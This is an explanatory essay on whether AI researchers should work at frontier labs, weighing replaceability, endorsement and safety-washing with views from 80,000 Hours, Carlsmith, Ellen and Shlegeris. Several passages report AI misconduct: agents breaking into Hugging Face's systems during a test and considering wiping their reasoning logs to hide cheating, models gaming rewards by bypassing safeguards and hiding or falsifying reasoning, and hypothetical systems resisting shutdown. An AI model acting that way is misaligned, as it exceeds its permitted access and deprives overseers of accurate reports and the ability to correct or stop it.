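# Does an AI researcher's choice of lab change the risk from AI, and who is responsible for the result?

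## What does a researcher decide by choosing a lab?

A few companies build the most advanced AI, and they compete hard for researchers. Whether a researcher should work for one of them is a disputed moral question, because many of the people who build these systems believe the systems could one day cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. The dispute is partly factual, about how one more employee affects the risk, and partly moral, about how responsible an employee is for what a whole company or industry causes.

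### The companies and the work

A frontier AI company, which people in the field usually call a lab, develops the most capable AI models. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Four American labs stand out at the end of 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division builds Gemini; and Meta, the owner of Facebook. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi-language daily Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models released by these four in the year up to 18 November, including 14 from OpenAI and 7 from Meta. The number of releases is a poor guide to quality, and *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on the tech blog TecAdmin, lists only three big American labs, leaving out Meta.

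It is unclear exactly which companies belong in this group. Alibaba, in China, launched its Qwen4-Max model in November. Shivam (2026) reported in *AI in 2026* that Amazon has released a model of its own and that Microsoft is investing in building models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists the French firm Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI as contenders.

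Most jobs at these companies are capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful or makes the company more successful at building them. This includes the work of engineers who train larger models, and also sales, marketing, recruitment and fundraising, since customers and investors pay for the next model. Safety work aims to lower the chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe. It includes alignment research (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), tests for dangerous abilities, and security against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some safety staff write the rules a company uses to decide whether a model is fit to release.

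A job title alone is not enough to tell which kind of work a person is doing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. Researchers widely regard this as an alignment technique, but it also made models far more useful to customers, and 80,000 Hours concedes that it arguably sped up the whole field.

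Capabilities jobs also differ in how much they speed progress. The same guide ranks training ever larger models as the work that speeds it most, and work after a model's initial training as less important. That ranking looks dated. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests, usually comes after initial training. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described it as one of the techniques now driving rapid gains.

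### Why the builders are worried

The basic worry is about a capable system with the wrong goal. Detrow and Brumfiel (2026) retold the standard illustration for American radio in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*. Someone asks an AI to make paper clips. It builds a small factory, then mines iron ore on a huge scale to make more. When people try to shut it down, it gets rid of them because they would stop it from making more paper clips. The AI doesn't need to be malicious to do any of this. Brumfiel granted that the story sounds silly.

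Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that people might not be able to switch off a system much more intelligent than any human. In *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue*, he told Detrow (2026) that such a system might be able to break into any device on the planet, and that it could quite naturally develop a wish to avoid being turned off. His argument needs both parts, because people could manage a weak system that resisted shutdown or a strong one that accepted it.

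Coxon pointed to a case from the summer of 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, although nobody had told them to. By Coxon's account, they did it because they thought it might help with the task, and they considered wiping the logs of their own reasoning to hide from humans that they had cheated. This is good evidence that current systems will break rules they appear to recognise in pursuit of a narrow goal. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because causing extinction would take abilities that nobody has yet seen in a model.

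Staff at the labs describe two further problems. As models become more capable, they get better at gaming their rewards, for example by bypassing a safeguard to get a higher score. They also show less of the reasoning that researchers had relied on to catch dangerous plans early, or replace it with a false account. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others thought the companies should stop training new models. Outsiders cannot check much of what they describe because the sources are anonymous and the models are unreleased.

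When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such filings routinely list every risk a company's lawyers can identify, so the warning is weaker evidence of Anthropic's beliefs than it seems, although extinction is an unusual risk to include.

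Not everyone in the industry shares the alarm. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the company that sells the labs their chips, called the fears a distraction but also said the labs would have to close if their models proved unsafe.

### Why they carry on

Part of the explanation is race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster and take less care because rivals may get there first. Coxon compared it to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. A company sees a rival reaching for the ring, decides it cannot stop the rival, and concludes it must get there first and do the job safely. If every company reasons this way, they all speed up, including those that would have preferred to go slowly.

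The commentator thezvi found the same logic in Anthropic's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On his reading, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it has AI do the work of building better AI, and it will take up pacing (deliberately slowing or limiting development) only as part of an industry-wide effort. In September the heads of the big companies agreed that development needed to slow down, but in November Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days.

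Release dates are a poor measure of how much care went into a model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees still feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Researchers who spoke to Huo for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) also thought the leading companies were too intent on racing while safety fell behind.

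### What there is to choose between

A researcher decides whether to join a lab at all, which lab to join, which role to take and, later, whether to stay. Some of these decisions recur every year. The role may change after the researcher has chosen it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that suggested other work to people who had applied for safety jobs. Pay packages often reward people for staying through the first few years, and until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

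Outside the labs there are four main places to work on the same problems:

- **Government.** The United States has its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain its AI Security Institute. Both do research as well as policy, and neither can match a lab's pay.
- **Nonprofits and think tanks.** METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research also works on AI safety. RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI study policy.
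- **Universities.** Groups at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere do safety research.
- **Other AI companies.** Some firms build medical or other products with AI and do not push the frontier forward.

A lab gives a researcher access to stronger models, more computing power and more information than an outsider can get, along with colleagues who know the systems. But the researcher also loses some independence of mind, because most people find it hard to think badly of a project that pays them well and employs their friends.

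In *Debate*, two writers, Ben and Lawrence, disagreed about what jobs researchers could find outside the labs. They had drawn their sides at random and argued them as hard as they could, but they still disagreed on this point after comparing notes. Ben guessed very roughly that the labs employed 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and he doubted that independent organisations could absorb that many. He thought most of them would otherwise work at another technology company or a trading firm. Lawrence thought that at least the strongest candidates had better options outside the labs.

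### The argument in its simplest form

The usual case against joining a lab rests on a general claim about employment.

1. An employee strengthens whatever the employer is doing.
2. If what the employer is doing makes the world worse, strengthening it makes the world worse still.
3. So joining a harmful project is harmful. By the same reasoning, joining a good one is good.

One argument against joining an AI lab is that people should not work for a net-negative institution, meaning one whose existence makes the world worse on balance. According to 80,000 Hours, the overwhelming majority of roles at a lab speed up progress towards very powerful systems, which leaves everybody less time to make those systems safe. It calls this simple argument very powerful, but also describes exceptions to it over several pages. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the matter at length in *Leaving Open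 Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he explains his decision to join Anthropic and help design Claude's character.

The argument does not establish which labs are harmful. A recruiter at Anthropic and a protester outside its offices could both accept every step and still disagree about whether Anthropic makes the world worse. Three objections apply to the argument itself, specifically to the link between the employer's effect and the employee's.

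One defence of taking a job at an AI lab is that somebody else would otherwise take it. The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened if they had not. If a friend drives you to the station and you would otherwise have caught a bus that arrived ten minutes later, the counterfactual effect of the lift is that you arrive ten minutes earlier. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined it. Labs have many applicants, so a researcher who turns one down may change little except who does the work. 80,000 Hours considers this defence weak, partly because the person who gets the offer is probably better at the work than the runner-up.

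**One researcher's effect may be small and still matter.** A researcher's marginal effect is the change made by adding them to everyone already at work. A restaurant can't serve dinner without its first cook, but a tenth may only save the others a few minutes, or get in their way. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted put the increase from one more AI researcher at 1/6,000, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading research conference, in 2021. Even that tiny fraction may matter a great deal if everybody's survival is at stake. The figure also assumes that researchers contribute equally, which they don't.

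**A researcher's work may reduce risk even if the lab as a whole increases it.** For example, a lab's security engineer may make the world safer, much as a fire officer makes a fireworks factory safer. But this work can also help the lab operate for longer and build more AI systems.

All three challenges concern effects, but a person might be responsible for a harm without having made much difference to it. Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that others commit, which a person takes on by contributing to it or taking part in it. Someone who knowingly lends a burglar a ladder is complicit in the burglary, even if the burglar had another ladder at home. Collective responsibility is the responsibility that a group, or people as members of a group, bear for what the group does together. When hundreds of students cut across the same lawn, no single crossing kills the grass, but together they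 wear a path through it, and it seems odd to say that nobody is to blame. 80,000 Hours relies on a similar intuition when it says there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if the work would get done anyway.

### The main answers

Some people hold that it is always wrong to do work that speeds up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. 80,000 Hours reports this view without naming anyone who holds it. A stricter version also rules out safety jobs at labs. Lawrence, arguing a side he had been assigned, defended something close to the stricter version. He argued that safety work inside a lab tends to turn into capabilities work, but he allowed an exception for a very few people whose research needs a lab's models or computing power.

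A reader who commented on Ben and Lawrence's debate argued that people who care about safety should join only the most careful company. If they refuse to help it, the reader said, a less careful one will take the lead. The reader compared them to the physicists who built the American atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but acknowledged that the Germans turned out to be nowhere close.

Another view is that a researcher can join any company, provided the role is in safety. 80,000 Hours comes close to this view. It thinks that people in certain roles can reduce the risk even at a company that is increasing it overall, and it guesses that securing powerful systems is useful whoever owns them. For other roles, it advises people to avoid a company unless they trust its leadership and structures.

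*Join and organise.* A researcher takes the job to change the company, by objecting internally, rallying colleagues or resigning publicly if it does something they can't accept. Ben defended part of this view, again on a side he had drawn by lot. He proposed that recruits publicly list their red lines before starting, and agree to quit if two out of three trusted outsiders told them to. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this, or that a lab would hire them if they did. 80,000 Hours treats influence over a company's culture as a possible bonus, and advises against making it a big reason to take the job.

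## How does a new employee add weight to a lab?

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, for Anthropic in November 2025 and published an account of his reasons. In a note to that account, he used vectors to explain the case against joining a harmful institution. A vector has a size and a direction, like a push on a cart. He wrote that, to a first approximation, new employees should expect to be an "additional multiplier/strengthener of whatever vector that institution represents". By this reasoning, if a company is pushing the world towards catastrophe, one more employee makes it push a little harder.

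Carlsmith then makes an exception, because the direction of a person's own work can outweigh the boost they give to everyone else's. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people and adds 1,000 units of risk, an average of one unit per employee. A safety researcher who strengthens the company as much as the average employee also adds one unit. If their research removes three units, they reduce risk by two units overall. If it removes only half a unit, they increase risk by half a unit, even though they worked only on safety.

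Nobody can measure these quantities for a real employee. Carlsmith recommends judging each case separately, allowing for bias and uncertainty, so he doesn't treat Anthropic's overall effect as decisive. He thinks that effect is probably positive, since he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he is less sure than he would like to be. He also knows safety-minded people at institutions he considers more likely to be harmful, and his intuition is that these particular people are right to be there. He doesn't try to settle whether joining could be wrong even when its effects are good, or how far one person's choice is tied to the choices of others who reason alike.

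### Research output

A new employee strengthens a lab most directly by doing good work. 80,000 Hours infers from the labs' high salaries and fast hiring that they are short of talent. If so, another able person would let a lab get more work done. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because rival labs bidding for the same few people would also drive up pay.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in speeding up AI, and he cites the work that Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, did on early GPT models, the predecessors of ChatGPT. But Amodei was an exceptional researcher in a much smaller field, so his case is a poor guide to what a typical hire adds in 2026.

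Carlsmith does a different kind of work. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, which developers call a model spec or constitution. He himself raises the serious objection that most of the risk may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not make those systems safer. He replies that an obedient system could still cause a catastrophe if its instructions were subtly wrong, just as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for. He adds that the line between obeying and disobeying may be blurred, and that the document's content also bears on other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. If the objection is mostly right, his work on the document does little for safety, and more of his total effect comes from the general help he gives Anthropic.

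### Endorsement

When somebody known for worrying about AI joins a lab, other people may conclude that the lab is trustworthy. Customers and politicians may worry less about it, and other researchers may apply to work there.

Some evidence supports the effect on recruits. Fortune (2024) reported that experienced AI researchers were getting pay packages as high as $10 million, and argued that a lab's record of caring about safety might become increasingly important in attracting them too. Its example was Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic to do basically the same job. His move and a run of resignations from OpenAI show that some people choose a lab this way, but not how many do or whether they work on safety once they arrive.

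Remmelt Ellen (2024) calls the effect safety-washing in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. He argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Ellen also complained that organisations outside the labs add to it. 80,000 Hours described the listings on its job board as handpicked to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems, and these included IT support at OpenAI and prompt engineering at Anthropic. He guessed that more than half of the board's readers knew little about the possible harms of such jobs. 80,000 Hours removed one listing he had flagged and defended the rest.

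Carlsmith concedes that joining Anthropic sends a signal. He says part of it is accurate, because he does feel more comfortable there than he would at some of its competitors. He wrote his post partly to limit the rest of the signal. In it, he gives a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future, says that Anthropic itself might play an important part in that, and argues that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

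One reader said that Carlsmith's post fully justified not working at Anthropic and that Carlsmith had somehow concluded the opposite. Another thought Carlsmith had just weighed the objections differently. Both had read the post, which is several thousand words long, but a job applicant who hears only that Carlsmith works at Anthropic gets the endorsement without the qualifications.

### Too many safety people in one place

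A hire also takes a person away from somewhere else. Carlsmith describes a worry that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the talent in AI safety. People who work together may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticise an employer they share with so many friends. They might do more good spread across governments, nonprofits and other companies. Concentrating them at Anthropic also means that much of the field would go wrong if the company did.

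He accepts that this is a real downside and that he is adding to it. In his defence, he says that his job is notably better for him at Anthropic than anywhere else, and that having many like-minded colleagues also has benefits. The first point is specific to him. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, for example, could do similar work at a government institute, so would need a different defence.

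### The loss of independent critics

Carlsmith had spent years writing publicly about AI risk, so the public could lose a critic when he joined Anthropic. Before joining, he negotiated what he would be free to write. Anthropic has to approve public writing about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also informally tells the company's communications staff what he plans to publish on AI.

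This is a generous arrangement by corporate standards, but Carlsmith still expects problems. Colleagues can pressure him informally, he can't share confidential information, and readers may discount what an employee says about the industry. He says he will treat it as a strong reason to leave if he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to. Few recruits have enough standing to negotiate such terms. Anthropic also once had secret agreements that barred people from criticising it. Carlsmith thinks these were bad, and notes that it has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

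Some people think the most important task is to restrain AI development, ideally through an enforceable global agreement, and that outsiders are better placed to work on it because the labs have strong reasons to resist. One reader suggested that Carlsmith could do more as a lobbyist or a diplomat working for a treaty. Carlsmith supports restraint, but he thinks people also need to learn how to make advanced AI safe, since many versions of restraint only give people more time for that research. He adds that a lab can itself help the push for restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation, but he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do these things when they would seriously hurt its business.

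The loss of a critic can also be temporary. In *What should you do next?* (2026), 80,000 Hours cites Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Both probably know more about labs for having worked in one. But 80,000 Hours chose them as successes, and it doesn't count the people who joined a lab and stopped speaking out. It also warns that governments and independent testers may hesitate to hire people who still have a financial stake in a lab.

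### Ideas that reach rivals

80,000 Hours thinks a lab's progress may speed up its rivals, because they race to catch up, learn from what it publishes, or benefit from leaks. It can also slow them down, since labs compete for the same chips, staff and investors. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Safety practices spread by the same routes. In 2023 Anthropic wrote a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions as its models become more capable. Within about a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had produced similar policies, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. If so, the few people who drafted the first policy affected three companies. But a policy is only useful if the company follows it. Carlsmith reports complaints that Anthropic quietly weakened its own. He thinks the changes may have been reasonable, but that they show the limits of voluntary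 rules under competition.

### How much the role matters

All these effects depend on what the person does, but to different degrees. A salesperson and a safety researcher produce very different work, but hiring either may reduce the supply of independent critics by almost the same amount.

80,000 Hours favours jobs in technical safety research, information security, some policy research and advocacy, and writing and running a company's safety rules, because this work directly addresses the main sources of danger. It expects these jobs to speed up AI less than most jobs at a lab do, and thinks some might even slow it down. An operations manager may also do a lot of good by helping the safety team work with the rest of the company. Some policy jobs are among those favoured, but policy staff have a conflict of interest because they help a company shape the laws that will govern it and its competitors.

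The organisation has become more cautious about how many jobs qualify. In 2023, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that many roles had high potential to reduce the risk. Since its 2024 revision, the guide has said that some roles do.

For everyone else, the guide's rule of thumb is that people should avoid work whose main effect is to bring transformative AI sooner, as long as nobody knows how to build it safely. It ranks training larger models as worse by this rule than work done after initial training, because it expects greater scale, better data and better algorithms to drive the next generation of models. But the guide also describes how fine-tuning a model or building an application around it leads to larger models, because a better product attracts investment that the company spends on them.

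Faster progress may also have benefits. 80,000 Hours says that slowing AI research could create a hardware overhang, in which chips keep accumulating and progress is more sudden when research speeds up again. Society would then have less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. Ellen replied to an earlier version of this argument that the supply of chips depends partly on the labs. They were buying so many that Nvidia couldn't keep up, which gave chipmakers a strong reason to expand. If he is right, slower research would also mean fewer chips, and the overhang would be smaller.

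### A safety technique that sold

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that may have sped up AI. After its initial training, a model has learned to continue text. When asked a question, it may answer or list similar questions, because both are common in its training data. After developers train it on people's ratings, it usually answers.

This gives the developers more control, which a safety researcher wants, and it gives customers a product that does what they ask. The researcher can't deliver one without the other, because in both cases the model is doing what people want. 80,000 Hours accepts that alignment research generally has both effects, but still guesses that much of it reduces the risk on balance. It also acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which alignment research has done so.

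In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argued that RLHF wasn't very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems.

A reader of Christiano's post found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the reader thought differed from the earlier GPT-3 almost only in its use of RLHF. The reader guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion or so of research investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and gave RLHF most of the credit.

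The figure is a guess, and the two sides were partly measuring different things. The reader estimated how much ChatGPT mattered, whereas Christiano compared RLHF with what developers would have used in its place. If another method would have produced a similar product at about the same time, ChatGPT could have mattered enormously and RLHF very little. Another commenter thought this likely, arguing that the team that built ChatGPT would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway.

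Christiano doesn't claim that all research on RLHF is good. He wants people to ask whether a project addresses a real alignment problem, and to stop assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. Carlsmith sees arguments on both sides, but thinks some people in AI safety have been too cautious about the danger that their work might speed up AI.

### Is safety research inside a lab harmful?

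Ellen goes much further, arguing that a technical safety researcher should expect to do harm by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Safety-washing is only one of his reasons.

Ellen thinks safety researchers can't catch up. Other engineers keep making models larger and connecting them to more of the outside world, and he doubts that anyone can invent a general method for containing all the resulting interactions. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help the company turn them into products, and research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Companies also change under competitive pressure. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do more commercial research, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. An employee who signed up for safety research may be told to do something else,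 and must then agree or get fired. Ellen had heard thirdhand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on Gemini, but he couldn't confirm it.

80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a job at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some of its readers. Another reader argued that if safety-minded people turned these jobs down, the labs would hire people who were less skilled and cared less about safety, and the safety-washing would go on almost as before. The reader added that the beliefs of people who work together tend to converge, so persuasive employees who worry about AI will make their colleagues more worried. By this logic, even a capabilities job could be worth taking, since colleagues may find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a safety specialist. But worried employees are usually outnumbered, and their colleagues can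 also make them less worried.

A commenter on a second forum asked Ellen whether he would prefer that nobody at the labs worked on safety. Ellen said he would welcome people who narrowed what AI systems are built to do, as engineers in other industries do before they certify a machine. But if a safety job was almost ceremonial, with no hope of keeping up, he would rather the labs left it empty and were open about their recklessness.

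The commenter doubted that the jobs were ceremonial, and gave four reasons why somebody might take one even if they were:

- They would know what was going on at a leading lab and could use that knowledge later.
- Capabilities researchers might take the danger more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who was worried.
- An employee can blow the whistle or leave a paper trail, and an outsider can't.
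- The company's internal politics might change, and it would help to have people already in place.

These reasons for having worried people at a lab don't depend on their research succeeding, and most would apply equally to worried staff who do no research, such as accountants. Ellen said his view depended on the whistleblowing. He had some hope that their presence would be good overall if they actually exposed bad engineering practice, but if they only talked to colleagues over lunch, he couldn't see when they would ever resist.

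### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research makes a more practical case for safety staff. He imagines a company in a rush that talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do. He thinks this is quite likely, either because the leading company is careless or because several companies are level and some of them are careless.

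In Shlegeris's scenario, the ten employees who are worried about AI risk have little influence. Staff are fairly free to start their own projects, as at many start-ups, but the company keeps the ten only as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Anything they introduce must need few resources and hardly inconvenience their colleagues, who would otherwise get rid of it. Within those limits they can gather evidence of danger, put basic precautions in place and do some alignment research. Many more worried people will be working outside the company, and Shlegeris wants them to prepare methods that the ten can use. He concludes that ten is much better than zero, and that every major developer should have at least a few such people.

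Other readers doubted that the ten could do even this much. One sceptic thought that almost nothing useful could be done without disturbing everyone else's work, and expected ten random people to achieve very little, though a well-chosen ten might manage something. Readers also disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them getting 3% of the company's total. If the company divided it equally among 1,000 researchers, the ten would get 1%, but a commenter who had argued for the higher figure thought they could get more by proposing obviously sensible projects. The sceptic put their share nearer 0.3%, because a careless company would value their work less than other people's, but thought they could still do useful research with that.

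Another worry was how the company would react. It might stop the ten from publishing evidence that made it look bad, or keep its riskiest project within a small trusted group. It might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them.

These objections lower the value of the ten, but not necessarily to zero. They also mean the case for joining depends heavily on the individual, since a researcher who is good at winning allies would be worth much more in that position than one who is only good at research.

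Shlegeris's argument favours working at the companies with the fewest safety staff. He usually advises people not to leave such a company, depending on their skills. He says the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, because many people there will already try to put reasonable precautions in place, so one more adds much less. He thinks Anthropic might still be worth joining if it is a good place to do safety research that other companies can use. 80,000 Hours instead advises people to prefer a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams working on them. Its advice is safer for somebody who might end up in a different job from the one they applied for, because a careless company would probably put them to work on capabilities.

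## Would someone else have done the same work?

A new employee adds little to a lab if somebody almost as good would have taken the job instead. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2013), gives the best-known version of this argument. MacAskill imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. Many people want such jobs, so if Sophie turns hers down, the charity will hire somebody slightly less efficient, who saves nine lives a week. She therefore saves only one additional life a week by accepting.

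MacAskill then turns to harmful work. Suppose Sophie could earn more as an engineer at a petrochemical company than in any other job, and would give much of her pay to charity. Somebody else would do the engineering if she didn't, so the company would emit about as much carbon dioxide either way. She might find ways to emit less, because she cares about the harm, unlike a typical engineer. Her donations would help people, and nobody would be worse off. MacAskill concludes that the company's emissions give her no reason to refuse the job.

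This reasoning depends on Sophie being no better than her replacement at the harmful part of the work. MacAskill's real-life example, Oskar Schindler, was deliberately worse at it. Schindler ran factories that supplied the Nazi army, kept them less efficient than another manager would have, and used his earnings to save 1,200 Jews. A capabilities researcher could hardly underperform on purpose for long, because labs choose people for the progress they are likely to make. The good Sophie does also depends on donations that her replacement wouldn't have made. A researcher who keeps the salary and does the same work as the runner-up can conclude only that taking the job does little harm.

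MacAskill doesn't extend the argument to careers he calls reprehensible, such as working as a hit man. He also grants that a job may violate somebody's deepest commitments, as it would for Bernard Williams's chemist, who could take a weapons job to keep someone more eager from getting it. He says in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in his example.

### Why 80,000 Hours changed its mind

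In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting the replaceability argument too simply, including as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. The argument shows that a person's real effect is smaller than it appears, but not how much smaller. A person can still cause a large harm even if half of the total harm would have happened anyway.

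80,000 Hours gave three reasons why the effect of taking a job is hard to estimate. An employer that loses its first choice may fail to find anyone else at the same salary. The first choice may be much better than the second. And if the second choice doesn't get the job, they do something else, which has its own effects. 80,000 Hours also objected on moral grounds to doing harm that someone else would otherwise do, comparing it to shooting someone just before a hitman does.

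In its guide to working at AI labs, 80,000 Hours also relies on the gap between an employer's first and second choice, though it concedes that hiring rounds don't select perfectly for performance. It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. This last reason is weaker than the others, because if nobody can tell whether a hire adds a tenth of a worker or nearly a whole one, the harm from a harmful job could be anywhere in that range, and a low figure might call for a different decision than a high one.

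Replaceability also reduces the good that a person does by taking a job. 80,000 Hours feared that this argument had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. A capabilities engineer who says that somebody else would have built the model has to accept that somebody else might have run a safety researcher's experiments too. The two cases differ only if one job is harder to fill than the other.

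### If the number of posts is fixed

Suppose a lab will hire exactly ten engineers. The counterfactual effect of taking one of these jobs is the difference between the work of the person hired and the work the runner-up would have done. If the new engineer completes 100 tasks a year and the runner-up would have completed 90, the lab gains 10 tasks a year. If hiring the runner-up would have taken three months longer, the runner-up would have completed only 67.5 tasks in the first year, so the new engineer adds 32.5 tasks that year and 10 in each later year.

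The gap between a lab's first- and second-choice candidates varies a lot. A lab with hundreds of strong applicants for a standard engineering job may lose little if its first choice turns the job down. When only one applicant knows how to do a specialised job, that person's refusal may leave nearly all of the work undone. Poor interviews also narrow the gap, because a lab that can't tell good candidates from very good ones will often rank them in the wrong order. 80,000 Hours' concession about imperfect hiring therefore weakens its own argument.

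The runner-up may also care less about safety, as one of Ellen's critics argued. If so, hiring the new engineer may make the lab safer, even though it also makes the lab work a little faster.

### If labs hire more when more people apply

A lab can add posts when good researchers become easier to find, and may start projects it would otherwise have put off. An extra researcher then adds to the industry's workforce, but also pushes some other people out of it.

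Economists calculate the split from two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage increase in the number of researchers labs want to hire when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage of researchers who leave for other work, or never come, when pay falls by 1%. Suppose one more researcher enters the market and will accept the going rate.

1. At the old rate there is now one more researcher than there are jobs, so pay falls slightly, by *p*%.
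2. Because researchers cost less, labs employ *d* × *p*% more of them.
3. Because the work pays less, *s* × *p*% of the existing researchers go elsewhere.
4. Pay stops falling once the extra jobs and the departures together make room for the newcomer. As a share of the workforce, the newcomer therefore equals *d* × *p*% plus *s* × *p*%, but the workforce has grown by only *d* × *p*%.

Dividing the growth by the newcomer cancels out *p*:

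net addition per newcomer = *d* / (*d* + *s*)

If demand has an elasticity of 1 and supply 0.5, each researcher who joins adds an average of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, of a worker. If 100 researchers joined, labs would employ about 67 more people, and about 33 others would leave or stay away. These elasticities could describe a lab with plenty of chips and more experiments than its staff have time to run. It would hire more people if salaries were slightly lower, and few qualified outsiders are waiting to join. A researcher who refuses to work in such an industry reduces its workforce by about two-thirds of a worker on average.

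If the elasticity of demand for researchers is 0.2 and the elasticity of supply is 2, the net addition is 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09. Of 100 people who joined, about 91 would take the place of others. This could describe labs that are short of chips, where extra researchers would mostly wait for computing time. Labs would hire few extra researchers even at lower pay, while many capable engineers at banks and software companies would move in or out of AI as pay changed. If one researcher refused to join, pay would rise very slightly and bring in, on average, about 0.91 of a replacement.

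Both pairs of numbers are made up, and only the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity matters. A demand elasticity of 0.2 with a supply elasticity of 0.1 also gives 0.67. If the demand elasticity is zero, the number of posts is fixed again and the net addition is zero. The net addition probably also changes over time. Training a researcher takes years, so high pay can't increase supply much this year, but it attracts students who will qualify later. Somebody who joins today may add most of a worker at first and much less in five years.

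The formula assumes that researchers are interchangeable and that pay adjusts until everybody who wants a job at that rate has one. If a lab pays more than it needs to and has a queue of good applicants, one more applicant only makes the queue longer. The formula also gives different results for one lab and for the whole industry. A single lab can hire from its rivals, so the supply of researchers to it is much more elastic than the supply to all the labs together. It may lose very little when somebody turns it down, but the rival it hires from then has a gap to fill.

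### Where everybody else ends up

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called the comparison with a runner-up the Simple Analysis. He argued that it misses the Iteration Effect: if the runner-up takes the job, someone else does the job the runner-up would otherwise have done, and so on along a chain. A complete analysis has to consider the change at every step.

Suppose a woman who tests models at a nonprofit takes an engineering job at a lab. The runner-up goes to a rival lab, and the person the rival would otherwise have hired goes to a bank. If both labs have a fixed number of posts, they employ the same number of people as they would have without her, but she has replaced the person who went to the bank. The nonprofit has a vacancy. If the rival instead creates an extra post for the runner-up, nobody goes to the bank, and the two labs employ one more person in total.

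The effect of a researcher's choice on risk depends partly on where other researchers end up. If a researcher takes a job at a careful lab, the runner-up may join a careless rival. A careless lab that is turned down may hire someone away from a careful one.

The vacancy at the nonprofit may matter more than any effect on the labs. In his debate with Ben, Lawrence said that METR and similar organisations seemed to find it difficult to hire, largely because of money and a lack of social support. If he is right, the tester is hard to replace at the nonprofit but may be easy to replace at the lab. Independent testing could then lose almost all the work she would have done, while the lab gains someone only slightly better than its second choice. If she had left a trading firm instead, the vacancy there would not have affected AI risk.

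### What happens when a skilled person disappears

Nobody can rerun a lab's history without one of its researchers, so economists have studied unexpected deaths, which usually have nothing to do with how well the person's work was going.

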